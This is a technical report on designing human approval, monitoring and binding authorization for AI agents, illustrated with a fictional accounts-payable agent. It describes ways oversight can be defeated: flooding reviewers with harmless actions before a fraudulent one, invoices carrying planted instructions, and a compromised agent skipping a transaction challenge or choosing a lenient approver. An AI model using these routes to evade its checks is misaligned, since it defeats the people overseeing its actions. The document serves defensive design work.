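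If a supplier's bank details are changed fraudulently, several payments might go to the new account before anyone notices, so the exposure is £50,000. The chance of fraud is 1 in 200, which makes the expected loss £250 per change. The clerk's review would save £34 of that, many times what the review costs, even though the clerk misses six frauds out of seven.

A higher catch rate can reverse the result. If the clerk caught 80% of bad payments, reviewing the £5,000 payment would save £2.00, twice what the review costs. That review would break even at a catch rate of 40%. At 1-in-2,000 odds, a £1 review breaks even on a payment of about £14,700 if the clerk catches 13.6% of bad payments, and on one of £2,500 if she catches 80%.

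Applying a rate from coding to payments is an assumption, and a finance clerk checking a payee and an amount might do much better or somewhat worse. A company that has planted test requests should use the rate it measured with them.

The chance of harm is usually the least certain estimate. A company that has seen two frauds in five years cannot tell whether the chance is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000, but it can check whether the difference would change its decision. If the bank-detail fraud were ten times rarer, review would save £3.40 and remain worthwhile. If the £5,000 fraud were ten times more common, review would also save £3.40 and would become worthwhile. So the company can be fairly confident about having a person check changes to bank details, but much less confident about leaving ordinary payments unreviewed.

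The formula also leaves out the legitimate requests that reviewers refuse. With the fullest prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewers refused about one legitimate request in seven. If the clerk refused them at the same rate and each wrong refusal cost £5 to sort out, that would add about £0.71 to the cost of every review. The £5,000 payment would then be only just worth reviewing at an 80% catch rate.

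The estimated saving needs a larger correction when an automated reviewer has already checked the request. The person then helps only by catching what the machine missed, and people may do badly on those cases. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If the same pattern held for bank details, human review after the classifier would save about £1.40 per change instead of £34, which is still slightly more than £1.

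ASD recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. The arithmetic suggests that adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two agents built on the same model may miss the same fraud, as may a classifier and a clerk who see the same information.

The clerk is much more useful if she can find out something the classifier cannot. Suppose she phones the supplier on the number the company had before the change, and the call costs £6 and exposes 90% of frauds. Even if an automated reviewer had already stopped 89% of frauds, the call would save about £25 per change. Giving a reviewer an independent way to check can therefore be worth more than asking her to read more carefully.

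### How each prompt weakens the others

We have treated the catch rate as fixed so far, but it probably falls as requests pile up, so adding a prompt for one action makes the reviewer less likely to catch problems in others. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, models this with a simulated reviewer who catches everything up to a certain number of requests. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

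The paper applies the model to 125 actions by a coding agent. A guard allows some actions and escalates others to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25 requests, escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while the best policy escalated 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, escalating everything let 39% of the dangerous actions through, while the best policy escalated 72% of all actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. The guard allowed some dangerous actions under the better policies, but fewer got through overall because the reviewer was less tired and caught more of those escalated.

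A company can't use these percentages to work out how many prompts its own staff can handle. The paper assumes how quickly a reviewer's attention declines, and two-thirds of its test actions were dangerous, a far larger share than a real reviewer would see. The direction of the result depends only on reviewers paying less attention as the number of prompts rises, which is consistent with the studies of approval fatigue.

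Suppose, using the same invented figures, that the clerk is past her capacity and still has a change of bank details to review. The change has an expected loss of £250, and each extra prompt before it lowers her catch rate by two percentage points, so each extra prompt costs the company £5 on that change alone. Reviewing the £5,000 payment saves only £2.00, even with an 80% catch rate. That review passes the test by itself but fails once the £5 is included.

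A company can rank the candidates for human review by *p* × *L* × *q* and work down the list until the reviewer's day is full. The rest go to automated review, even if human review of them would have been worth a pound. If it would have been worth far more than a pound for many of them, the company needs another reviewer.

An attacker can also exhaust reviewers' capacity. In the paper's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to get the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack began to work only at about 100. Escalating less delayed the attack, but with enough harmless actions it succeeded under either policy. Against the accounts-payable agent, an attacker could email dozens of small, slightly odd invoices in the morning and the fraudulent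 one after lunch. Besides escalating less, the company could limit how many approval prompts a single supplier can cause in a day.

### Approving an action, a plan or a workflow

A prompt can also cover more than one action, which saves attention but changes what the reviewer is able to judge.

Approving each action separately gives the most precise control. The clerk sees one payee, one account and one amount, and the system can hold the payment until she answers. But this method takes the most effort for routine work, and it doesn't show her how the action connects with earlier ones.

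A person can approve a whole plan with one decision, as when a clerk approves a list of 40 payments for the week. Judging by how often Claude Code users reject each, people seem more willing to push back on plans than on individual prompts. But something the agent reads partway through, such as an invoice with planted instructions, may cause it to depart from the approved plan.

Enforceable limits can let a person approve many actions with one decision. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those terms. The director decides once a month, and the limits still hold if something misleads the agent during the run,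 though they would not stop an error that falls within them.

Long plans may also need checks along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for scheduling these checks to minimize the user's expected time. The total includes the time spent confirming each checkpoint, plus the time to find the first error, correct it and redo the work that followed, weighted by the probability of that error occurring at each step. More frequent checks add confirmation time but shorten the search for an error and reduce repeated work, so checks should be closer together where steps are less reliable.

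In a test, 48 people supervised simulated agents with built-in mistakes. Thirty-nine preferred intermediate checks, which cut completion time by about 14%, to a single check at the end. But the model assumes that the agent can redo any step that went wrong. That holds for preparing the week's payments, where a wrong match means some rework, but not for releasing them, because the agent can't redo a payment that has left the bank.

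Some harm is not part of the plan and can't be seen in any single action. Hossain and colleagues (November 2026) call this a cumulative violation, meaning an action that looks permitted but completes a workflow the user has forbidden, such as sending the auditor the file of raw invoice rows. A local violation is visible in the request itself, for example a transfer to a prohibited recipient.

Their monitor looks for cumulative violations by recording where data came from. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the history of everything that went into it, so a summary based on raw invoice rows stays linked to those rows. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's original restriction and returns allowed, violation or unknown. The system can then let allowed actions go ahead, block violations and ask a person about unknowns.

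In tests, the monitor detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Without its memory of earlier steps, it detected only 16 of the 80, which is strong evidence that checking actions one at a time misses most cumulative harm. It detected 30 when it could not compare actions with the user's own restriction, so general warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for knowing what the user ruled out.

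Reviewers had trouble with the longest chains, where a violation depended on links across several steps, even when the prompt gave them the facts. They approved 7 of 30 harmful requests when the prompt plainly stated the consequence, and 7 of 30 when it included a full log. Those groups are small, but there is no sign that better wording solves the problem. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain as a diagram or step by step.

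The monitor also depends on complete records. When the researchers withheld some of the event data and blocked every unknown result, the agent finished only 77% of its legitimate tasks. A company could send the unknowns to people instead, but one application with poor logs would soon use up the reviewers' capacity.

The accounts-payable agent can also take actions that are risky only in combination. If it changes a supplier's bank details on Monday and pays the supplier on Tuesday, each request looks ordinary to a clerk who sees only that one. Plan approval with a ceiling can cover the routine payment run, but the system has to take Monday's change into account when it checks Tuesday's payment.

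### When a person should decide anyway

Based on catch rates alone, the classifier in Anthropic's experiment should make nearly every decision. There are other reasons to give some decisions to a person, but none justifies asking for approval of every action.

One argument for human approval is accountability. ASD describes a group of agents that approve payments together, each handling a small part of the work. When a payment goes wrong, the scattered logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to explain what happened or who is responsible. If a person made the decision, an auditor or a cheated supplier has someone to ask. An engineer at the technology company Gusto told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", and switches off auto mode to check each call by hand when working on production systems.

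But a person can be responsible without approving each payment. A finance director can answer for the limits on the agent's payments, much as the director at Terminal 3 sets the terms of each payroll run. A clerk who has half a minute per request and cannot check the bank account is accountable mainly in the sense that others can blame her. Accountability is a good reason to name a person for every type of action, but it justifies asking that person about an individual action only if she has the information and the authority to refuse it. Where the law requires human oversight, the company has to provide it regardless of how the calculation comes out.

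A catch rate is less informative for contested judgements, because it assumes that people agree on what counts as harmful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had three simulated reviewers label its 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the cautious one 45. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When reviewers disagree that much, a machine that "catches more" may only be applying one person's judgement more consistently. An accounts department faces similar decisions, such as whether to withhold payment from a long-standing supplier over a disputed delivery.

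This evidence is weak because the reviewers were language models told to take different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was inevitable. Disagreement is also a reason not to leave the decision to whichever clerk is on duty. A company can often set a policy once and let a machine apply it. The paper sensibly distinguishes decisions where the truth eventually comes out, as in banking fraud. For those, it recommends measuring both the person and the machine against the truth and using the better one. Most of the accounts-payable agent's decisions are of this kind, but the disputed delivery is not, so a manager should decide it.

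The strongest argument for human review, at least for a few actions, comes from rare catastrophic losses. Under the expected-cost rule, a 1-in-200 chance of losing £50,000 and a 1-in-20,000 chance of losing £5 million both come to £250, even though the company could survive the first loss many times and the second might end it. Nobody can estimate a 1-in-20,000 chance from a few years of records. A classifier that misses an attack once may also well miss it again, so an attacker who finds a gap can keep using it. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped Anthropic strengthen auto mode, the classifier still missed 7% of the test's synthetic attacks, which Apollo had designed to defeat it.

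A reviewer who catches 14% of dangerous requests offers little protection against a ruinous loss, and a hard limit offers much more. If the agent's credentials cannot move more than £250,000 in a day, a £5 million loss would take weeks of undetected fraud. The company should therefore forbid the agent from taking catastrophic actions where it can, and have staff carry them out by hand.

The agent will still have to prepare some large actions. Because these are rare, having a person decide on each one adds little work and helps protect against a serious mistake. A treasurer who sees two such requests a month won't tire of them and can spend an hour on each. IMDA suggests that approvers of high-risk actions also write a justification, which at least makes it harder to approve by reflex.

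### The accounts-payable agent's actions, sorted

The table below shows how the invented company might sort its actions. The £15,000 limit is roughly where a £1 review breaks even, given a 13.6% catch rate and a 1-in-2,000 chance of fraud. The other limits are illustrative.

| Action | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and supplier records | Allow | The agent needs them for its work, and separate rules cover sending data out |
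| Match an invoice to an order and draft a payment | Allow | A clerk can discard the draft |
| Pay up to £15,000 on a matched invoice, to an account unchanged for 90 days | Automated review | Fraud is unlikely, and a daily cap limits repeated losses |
| Pay more than £15,000, or pay without a matching order | Ask a person | The possible loss, or the departure from routine, justifies the review |
| Correct a supplier's phone number | Automated review | A false number could defeat a later phone check, so the system also keeps the old one |
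| Change a supplier's bank details | Ask a person | Several payments could follow; the clerk phones the supplier on the old number |
| Pay an account that changed within 90 days | Ask a person, unless someone confirmed the change by phone | The payment may complete a fraud that began with the change |
| Email a payment notice to the supplier's usual address | Automated review | The message leaves the company, but its content is predictable |
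| Send any other file outside the company | Ask a person | The file may contain data from earlier steps that should stay inside |
| Withhold payment over a disputed delivery | Ask a manager | The judgement is contested, and a supplier relationship is at stake |
| Pay out more than £250,000 in a day | Forbid | The company could not absorb repeated losses of that size; the treasurer makes such payments by hand |
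| Change its own permissions or payment limits | Forbid | The agent could move any other action into a weaker group |
| Delete payment logs | Forbid | The agent has no need to, and investigators would lose the evidence |

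## Making an approval binding

Once a company has decided which actions need a person's approval, it has to ensure that they cannot go ahead without it. Suppose the clerk clicks "approve" in the accounts-payable agent's chat window. The agent then calls the payment service with the same access token it would have used without the click, so the service cannot verify that anyone approved the payment. An approval is binding only if the application that carries out the action can verify that the approval exists and covers only that action.

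### Why a click in the agent's window is not enough

Under the July 2026 draft by Kasselman and colleagues, an agent may pause and ask its user to confirm a step. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, supports this pattern. But the agent "MUST NOT treat local UI confirmation alone as sufficient authorization". The confirmation has to lead to a grant from the authorization server, usually the company's identity provider, which makes the final decision. If the server determines that a request needs a person's explicit consent, it should refuse the request or obtain the consent first.

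A local confirmation also does not stop a thief who has copied the agent's token, because the thief never sees the prompt. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, observes that "human approval" in current agent systems often means only a local confirmation, which the receiving application cannot check. DeCock follows identity standards for Duende, which sells identity software.

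Kasselman and colleagues recommend having the authorization server itself handle the user's confirmation, and they suggest using CIBA, an existing protocol, for this.

### CIBA, step by step

CIBA, or Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets software ask for a person's approval on a separate device. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, had in mind cases such as a bank teller identifying a customer, or a shopper using a phone to authorise a payment at a till. With the accounts-payable agent, it would work like this:

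1. **Request.** The agent's software authenticates to the identity provider and asks for a token. It states what access it wants and gives exactly one hint about whom to ask, such as the clerk's email address. It can add a short message for her and propose a time limit.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The identity provider checks the request and immediately returns a request number that is valid for a limited time. Nobody has approved anything yet.
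3. **Message.** The identity provider contacts the clerk's phone, typically through an app.
4. **Authentication.** The clerk proves who she is on the phone, so the agent never handles her credentials.
5. **Decision.** She allows or refuses the request.
6. **Token.** If she allows it, the identity provider issues an access token. Depending on how the company registered the software, it either keeps asking for the result (every five seconds by default), waits for a notice and then collects the token, or receives the token directly. If she refuses or time runs out, it gets no token.

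The request number stops working once the software has exchanged it for a token, but one approval can still allow more than the clerk intended. The identity provider may issue a refresh token with the access token, as in the specification's sample response. The agent could then use the refresh token to obtain more access tokens without asking her again. A company that wants one approval per payment should configure its identity provider not to issue refresh tokens with approvals.

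The access token may also be too broad. In basic CIBA, the software requests a scope, which is a named category of access such as "payments". The message on the phone serves mainly to match the two devices, and the specification suggests putting a random code in it. The token isn't limited to what the message describes, so if the clerk reads "Pay €4,200 to the packaging supplier" and taps "allow", the token might still cover other payments.

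CIBA allows extra parameters, so a company could add the transaction's details in a structured form that the payment service can check. OAuth has a published standard for such details, called Rich Authorization Requests.

The agent's software would still be describing its own request. An attacker who controlled the software could present a transfer to themselves as the month's office rent. CIBA allows the software to sign its request, but a signature shows only who wrote the message and that nobody altered it on the way. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, makes the message mandatory in its version of CIBA. The approver therefore always sees a message, but it could still be false.

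### Approvals that arise mid-task

Kasselman and colleagues recommend CIBA, but with a reservation. In CIBA, the requesting software (here, the agent) starts the process, which they say "doesn't map well" to approvals that become necessary while a task is under way. The agent can request approval only if it has already detected that approval is needed. Often the payment service detects this first, because it receives the call, looks up the payee and finds that the bank account is new. CIBA has no standard way for the service to send the agent back for approval of that particular payment.

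A separate OAuth standard, for step-up authentication, lets an application require a more recent or stronger sign-in. That sign-in establishes that the clerk is present, but not that she agrees to the payment.

The authors raised the same problem at a working group meeting in June 2026. The minutes, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record some debate over whether the application should handle such late approvals instead. Lombardo writes in *Assembly Required* that the gap has since led to a new proposal, in which the receiving application starts the process. Lombardo is one of the draft's authors, as are three of the four people who wrote the proposal.

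### The transaction challenge

The proposal comes from Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*. Its worked example is a £5,000 payment to a company called Example Ltd. Suppose that Example Ltd is one of the invented company's suppliers and that its bank details changed last month, so the company's rules require a person. The draft separates the agent from the "client", which here is the program the clerk uses to work with the agent. The payment then takes ten steps:

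1. The agent asks the payment service to pay £5,000, using its ordinary access token.
2. The payment service determines that this payment needs its own approval.
3. It turns the call down for now and returns a challenge, which is a signed description of the payment.
4. The agent passes the challenge to the client without changing it.
5. The client checks the signature and submits the challenge to the identity provider.
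6. The identity provider checks the challenge as well, works out who has to approve the payment and obtains that person's decision.
7. If the answer is yes, the identity provider issues the client an access token that describes the approved payment.
8. The client gives the token to the agent.
9. The agent repeats its request to the payment service, this time with the new token.
10. The payment service compares the token with the request and the original challenge, and pays if they match.

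People can take a while to answer, so the client doesn't hold a connection open during step 6. As in CIBA, it receives a request number and checks back at intervals. The number means only that the identity provider has accepted the challenge for processing.

The challenge contains several fields, and each rules out a different misuse of the approval:

| Field | In the £5,000 example | What it binds |
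|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The payment service | The token works only at the application that demanded the approval |
| `aud` (audience) | The identity provider | The payment service accepts an approval only from the server it named |
| `exp` (expiry) | Five minutes after issue | Nobody can submit an old challenge |
| `txn` (transaction) | A unique identifier | The token answers this challenge, and not another for the same amount |
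| `authorization_details` | Start a payment of £5,000.00 to Example Ltd | The token covers this action, amount and payee |
| `reason` | Approval is required before the payment starts | The approver reads the payment service's explanation, which the agent cannot rewrite |
| `act` (actor, optional) | The agent's identifier | One agent cannot use another agent's approval |

The payment service writes the description because the agent may be compromised. The client and the identity provider have to rely on the signed challenge or the payment service's own records, and treat anything the agent adds as advisory. If an attacker made the agent call the payment "office rent", the approver's phone would still show £5,000 to Example Ltd. The same service also executes the payment, so the description is less likely to differ from the payment that is made.

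The signature doesn't show that the payment should be made. If a forged email has led the agent to change the supplier's bank details, the challenge will accurately describe a payment that goes to a fraudster. The draft's example would make this fraud hard to spot, because it names the payee but gives no bank account. A token that approves £5,000 to Example Ltd would match the payment whichever account the money went to. The draft leaves the contents of `authorization_details` to each application, so the invented company should require the account number there.

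A compromised agent might also try to avoid the challenge altogether. The payment service may send a challenge only if the agent announces in its request that it can handle one, or if the service knows this by other means. If neither condition holds, the service should refuse the payment. If it let the payment through, the agent could escape approval by leaving out the announcement.

An agent may announce support only if it can reach a client, and the clerk's computer might be off during the overnight run at 2 a.m. The company would need a client that runs all night and an approver willing to answer, or it could hold these payments until morning.

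### Who may approve

In CIBA, the requesting software names the person to ask, so a compromised agent could pick the colleague most likely to tap "allow". The identity provider has to check that the person named is a real user, but CIBA has no rule about whether that user may approve payments, and the company has to add one.

With the transaction challenge, the identity provider chooses the approver under the company's policy, and the approver doesn't have to be the person the agent is working for. The clerk can start the payment run while a treasurer approves the £5,000 payment. Rosomakho and colleagues give other examples, such as an agent that requests a file belonging to someone other than its user, or a software release that needs the organisation's consent. Separating the two roles prevents a dishonest clerk, or someone who has taken over her session, from approving the payment alone.

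The separation fails if the policy is too loose. If any member of the finance team may approve, the clerk can approve her own request. The rule might even cover the user account that an administrator created to let the agent join the team's chat channel. The policy should exclude the requester and every account that belongs to an agent. A policy can also be too narrow. If only one treasurer may approve payments, she may lend a colleague her phone and passcode when she goes on holiday, and then nobody can tell who approved what. Naming a deputy in advance avoids this.

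The approver may not be a person. The draft allows a "policy authority" to approve, and the identity provider can issue the token without contacting anyone. The token has no required field that names the approver. The payment service can verify that the identity provider authorised the payment, but it can't verify from the token alone that a human did. If the company wants a person to decide, it has to set that rule in the identity provider and keep records of who answered.

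### What the approver sees

Rosomakho and colleagues recommend giving the approver enough information to understand the action, but they don't define how much is enough. Their sample would show the action, the amount, the payee's name and a one-line reason. That is close to the prompt with the second-least detail in the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Many harmful requests still got through with that prompt.

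The payment service may not have the most important information, which is when and why the supplier's bank details changed. The finance system holds that record, and the payment service's challenge will omit it unless someone has connected the two systems. The draft has an optional field for the web address of a page with more information. The payment service or a party it trusts must control that address. The company could use the page to show the invoice, the old and new account numbers, and the email that prompted the change. If the page contradicts the signed challenge, the challenge takes precedence.

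CIBA's message field has much less room. The specification asks for a short message in plain characters because some devices have small displays. A code and an amount will fit, but the history of a supplier's account won't, so the approver needs another trustworthy place to look it up. A link from the agent would be unsuitable because it could take her to a page that an attacker had prepared.

More detail also exposes the company's business to more systems. A challenge can reveal who is paying whom, and the token repeats much of that information. Rosomakho and colleagues advise against logging the challenge or the token unless necessary. They also suggest that the client let a user decline before it sends sensitive details to the authorization server. This matters most when another organisation runs that server.

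### How long to wait, and what silence means

The sample messages in the specifications and product manuals keep a request open for only minutes. The examples in CIBA and Ping Identity's *PingFederate Server* documentation last 120 seconds, the transaction challenge's example lasts 300, and one from Transmit Security requests 600. These values are illustrations, but a developer may well copy them.

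A two-minute window is reasonable for a shopper at a till, but a treasurer in a meeting would miss the request, and one who wanted an hour to look into a large payment would run out of time. With a long window, though, an invoice could be paid twice. Suppose the agent requests approval at 10 a.m., the clerk gets tired of waiting and pays the invoice by hand at noon, and the treasurer approves the original request at 4 p.m. To prevent a second payment, the payment service should check that the invoice is still unpaid just before it releases the money.

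The transaction challenge has separate time limits for the challenge itself, the pending request and the finished token. To give the treasurer four hours to decide, the company should extend the first two. The token can stay short-lived, at 120 seconds in the example, because the client normally collects it within seconds of the decision.

If nobody answers, both protocols end without issuing a token. No answer therefore counts as a refusal, provided that the payment service requires the approved token, but with CIBA it might not. A developer annoyed by stalled payments could program the agent to fall back on its ordinary token after a timeout, and if the payment service accepts that token, the payment goes through without approval.

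Retries are another danger because neither specification stops an agent from asking again after a refusal or a timeout, though software can tell the two apart by their error codes. An agent that started a new two-minute request each time the last one expired would send the treasurer 30 prompts an hour, and she might eventually tap "allow" just to silence her phone. The company should limit retries, pass unanswered requests to the deputy, and treat a refusal as final until a person reopens the matter.

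CIBA has an optional defence against unwanted prompts called a user code, a secret that the person gives to the software before it can send a request to their phone. The software must ask for the code every time and may not store it. That works when the person is using the software at the time, but it doesn't suit an agent that runs overnight or needs approval from somebody else.

### When the payment changes after approval

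The identity provider may approve less than the transaction challenge specifies, but never more, and the token is valid only for what it describes. If Example Ltd corrects its invoice from £5,000 to £5,200, the old token doesn't cover the new payment. The agent has to ask again, and the payment service issues a new challenge.

It is less clear whether the approval covers a smaller payment, because the draft doesn't specify whether £5,000 is an exact amount or a ceiling. An exact amount is safer, but it can block legitimate payments. If the company pays the packaging supplier's €4,200 invoice from a sterling account, the exchange rate may change the cost in pounds between approval and payment, so the payment would no longer match the approval. Approving the amount in euros solves this. A ceiling tolerates small changes, but the agent could then use one approval for five payments of £1,000.

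Making each token single-use prevents that. Rosomakho and colleagues recommend it for high-impact actions and for actions, such as payments, that have a further effect each time they are repeated. The payment service must keep a record of the tokens or transaction identifiers it has already accepted. Otherwise, an agent that lost its connection and tried again could pay the same £5,000 twice. For high-impact actions, the draft also recommends tying the token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key.

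A payment can also change while its description stays the same. The draft allows the token to refer to a record in the payment service instead of containing the details. If the treasurer approves "draft payment 88" while the agent can still edit it, the agent could replace the account number and the token would still match. The same thing could happen if the token named only the supplier and the payment service looked up the bank account when it sent the money. The company should either lock these records while approval is pending or put the amount and account number in the token itself. Any change to the account should then require a new approval.

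### What a company can use now

CIBA has been a final OpenID specification since September 2021, and the OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* includes a stricter version for financial services. Several vendors offer CIBA, including Connect2id, whose server typically contacts an app on the user's phone, and Ping Identity, whose *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* page documents it for the PingOne cloud product. These products provide the prompt and the token, but the company has to arrange separately for the payment service to check the token against the payment.

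Such a check would probably use Rich Authorization Requests, and the transaction challenge cannot work without them. The standard is finished, but support is uneven. DeCock wrote in August 2026 that Duende was still considering whether to add it to its products.

The transaction challenge is an early proposal. Its first version is dated 25 June 2026 and expires on 27 December unless renewed, and no second version seems to have appeared. The design changed shortly before publication. In the May working copy of *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), the identity provider returned a transaction token, a newer type that carries the context of a request between services. The June version uses an ordinary access token so that applications can keep their existing checks.

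Rosomakho's proposal also has competition. In May, Judith Kahrer proposed a protocol on the OAuth mailing list in which the authorization server, not the receiving application, asks the agent's software for more evidence before issuing a token. In reply, Lombardo (2026) described two problems with his own earlier draft. It was hard to define how many kinds of challenge an application might send, and the challenge had to fit in the limited space of a message's header because protocols such as the Model Context Protocol already use the body. He thought Rosomakho had made the first problem easier by covering only transactions. The IETF (2026) lists slides on both newer proposals from the OAuth working group's July sessions. A company that builds on either proposal now should expect to rework its implementation.

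The rule against relying on a local click comes from a draft best-practices document, and the working group's successor document may change it. A company can follow the rule without waiting for the new protocols.

The simplest way to make approvals binding for the accounts-payable agent is to keep them inside the payment service. Many payment systems already let one person prepare a payment and another release it. The company would let the agent prepare payments but not release any that need a person's approval. The treasurer would sign in to the payment service and release those herself. No token has to carry her approval between systems, because she gives it in the same application that makes the payment. But each application then has its own approval screen and list of approvers, which becomes hard to manage if dozens of applications need them.

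A company with many such applications could use CIBA but have the agent gateway, rather than the agent, send the approval request. The gateway holds the payment call, so it can show the treasurer the real amount and account, and it forwards the call only after she agrees. This way, the agent doesn't describe its own request, and approvals can arise mid-task. The payment service must refuse payments that arrive by any other route.

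## From runtime signals to a response

Binding approvals protect only the actions that a company has chosen to hold for review. Everything else the accounts-payable agent does goes ahead at once, so the company relies on runtime signals to learn that something is wrong. Most signals are weak evidence. If the agent signs in three times as often as usual, a thief may be using its credentials, or the agent may be busier because it is the last working day of the month. The company therefore needs responses milder than shutdown and an estimate of how many of its alarms are false.

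### Where signals come from

Sign-in logs record which tokens an agent requested and when, but not what it did with them. According to Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents*, when an agent has its own user account, Entra records sign-ins by the agent's identity in the service principal log and sign-ins by the user account among the non-interactive user sign-ins. An administrator who watched only the service principal log would miss unusual access to the accounts-payable agent's mailbox.

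A gateway records the calls themselves, including the payee and amount of each payment. Okta announced a gateway in September 2026 that enforces policy and logs interactions in real time, according to SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance*. Other monitoring works from inside the agent. ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, has bought Traceloop, whose technology can follow an agent's reasoning and decisions. This tracking requires support from the platform that runs the agent or changes to the agent's code, according to Techzine's *ServiceNow moves beyond control tower to govern and kill enterprise AI* (2026).

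Refused requests are useful because they show what an agent tried to do. If the accounts-payable agent requests payroll files, it may have followed instructions planted in an invoice, or a developer may have typed the wrong address. Ten refusals in a row are hardly stronger evidence than one, since software often repeats a failed call automatically.

The delegating user's risk state matters even when the agent behaves normally. If the clerk's password turns up in a leaked list, anyone who has it can ask the agent to pay invoices, and the agent will do so in its usual way.

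Reports from staff tend to arrive late, but they can contain facts that aren't in any log. Suppose the packaging supplier phones to ask why its invoice is unpaid, and the clerk finds that the money went to a new account. If the supplier says it never changed its bank, the company has better evidence of fraud than any sign-in pattern could provide.

Some attacks show up only when someone combines these sources. Kasselman and colleagues recommend correlating events across agents, tools and services to find patterns such as the reuse of a stolen token or an unexpected sequence of actions. The company can connect a change of bank details in the finance system's log with a later payment in the payment service's log only if both systems record the same identifiers for the agent and the supplier.

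### What Entra detects

Microsoft Entra ID Protection learns an agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. In May 2026, Microsoft listed six detections for agents. The harmless explanations in the table are illustrative.

| Detection | Trigger | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent tries to reach something it doesn't usually use | Its owner has given it a new task |
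| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | It is the end of the month |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach something it has no permission for | An administrator has just removed the permission |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra has flagged | The clerk is working from abroad |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised | The administrator is mistaken |
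| Microsoft Entra threat intelligence | The activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft | The company is testing its own security |

Five of these are automatic. The "confirmed compromised" entry records a person's conclusion, so staff can use it to turn the supplier's phone call into a signal Entra can act on.

Microsoft labelled all six detections "offline". For sign-ins in general, Microsoft uses a real-time model that quickly evaluates limited information during the sign-in, and an offline model that examines fuller data afterwards. An offline detection therefore comes too late to refuse the sign-in that triggered it, and can affect only later requests for tokens. Microsoft's deployment guidance describes blocking agents before they can complete an attack, but that can work only if the attacker needs another token. In June, Microsoft still described agent detections as a preview.

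After a detection, ID Protection assigns the agent a low, medium or high risk level, but a Conditional Access policy has to act on that level to stop the agent. Microsoft supplies a policy that automatically blocks high-risk agent identities. It advises companies to check that this policy is on and to decide whether to block medium-risk agents too. Companies need a separate policy for agents' user accounts.

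For delegated access, the company also needs a policy that blocks risky users. If a thief is using the clerk's account to direct the agent, the "risky user" detection may raise the agent's risk level, but blocking only the agent's identity would leave the thief's session running.

After investigating, an administrator can clear an agent in two ways. "Confirm safe" sets Entra to avoid flagging similar activity in future, while "Dismiss risk" closes the case but lets Entra continue to flag such activity. Dismissal is safer for a month-end spike, because an attacker could act on the same day.

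The forged-email fraud might not trigger any of Entra's automatic detections, because the agent uses the finance system and the payment service every day, has permission for both and signs in at its usual rate. The detections are better suited to stolen credentials and agents that start using new systems. The company needs records of the payments themselves to catch misuse of ordinary permissions.

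### How a signal travels between systems

When one system flags an agent as risky, other systems need that information. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework provides a standard way to send it. A transmitter, such as an identity provider, sends signed messages to subscribed receivers, such as a payment service. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of message for the framework, including ones for a revoked session, a changed credential and a changed risk level.

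Suppose an administrator confirms the fraud after the supplier's call, and the identity provider raises the agent's risk from low to high. It could send the payment service the following event, in which the values are invented:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The company's identity provider | The sender, whose signature the payment service checks |
| `aud` | The payment service | The intended receiver |
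| `jti` | `evt-4471` | A unique identifier, which helps the receiver recognise a duplicate |
| `iat` | 10:02:40 | When the sender issued the message |
| `txn` | `case-88` | A reference that can link related messages |
| `sub_id` | The agent's identifier | The party whose risk has changed |
| `events` | `risk-level-change` | The type of event, which contains the remaining fields |
| `principal` | `USER` | The kind of party involved |
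| `previous_level` | `LOW` | The earlier risk level |
| `current_level` | `HIGH` | The new risk level |
| `risk_reason` | `SUPPLIER_DENIES_BANK_CHANGE` | Why the level changed |
| `initiating_entity` | `admin` | An administrator's action caused the event |
| `event_timestamp` | 10:02:31 | When the risk level changed |

A real event gives the times as seconds since the start of 1970. The risk event requires only `principal` and `current_level`. The named values for `principal` include users, devices and sessions, but not agents. The specification's abstract mentions "human or robotic users", so `USER` is defensible, but both sides should agree on it beforehand. Otherwise, the payment service might treat the clerk as the risky party.

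The event also contains no instruction, and the standard doesn't define how dangerous `HIGH` is, so the response depends on the receiver. The payment service might block the agent, hold its payments for approval or do nothing. It couldn't use the event to hold only the suspect payments, because the event doesn't identify the supplier or the bank account.

A `session-revoked` event is more definite, because it means that a particular session has ended. It is especially useful to applications that verify tokens themselves, which otherwise get no notice of a revocation. But an application that hasn't subscribed won't receive the event.

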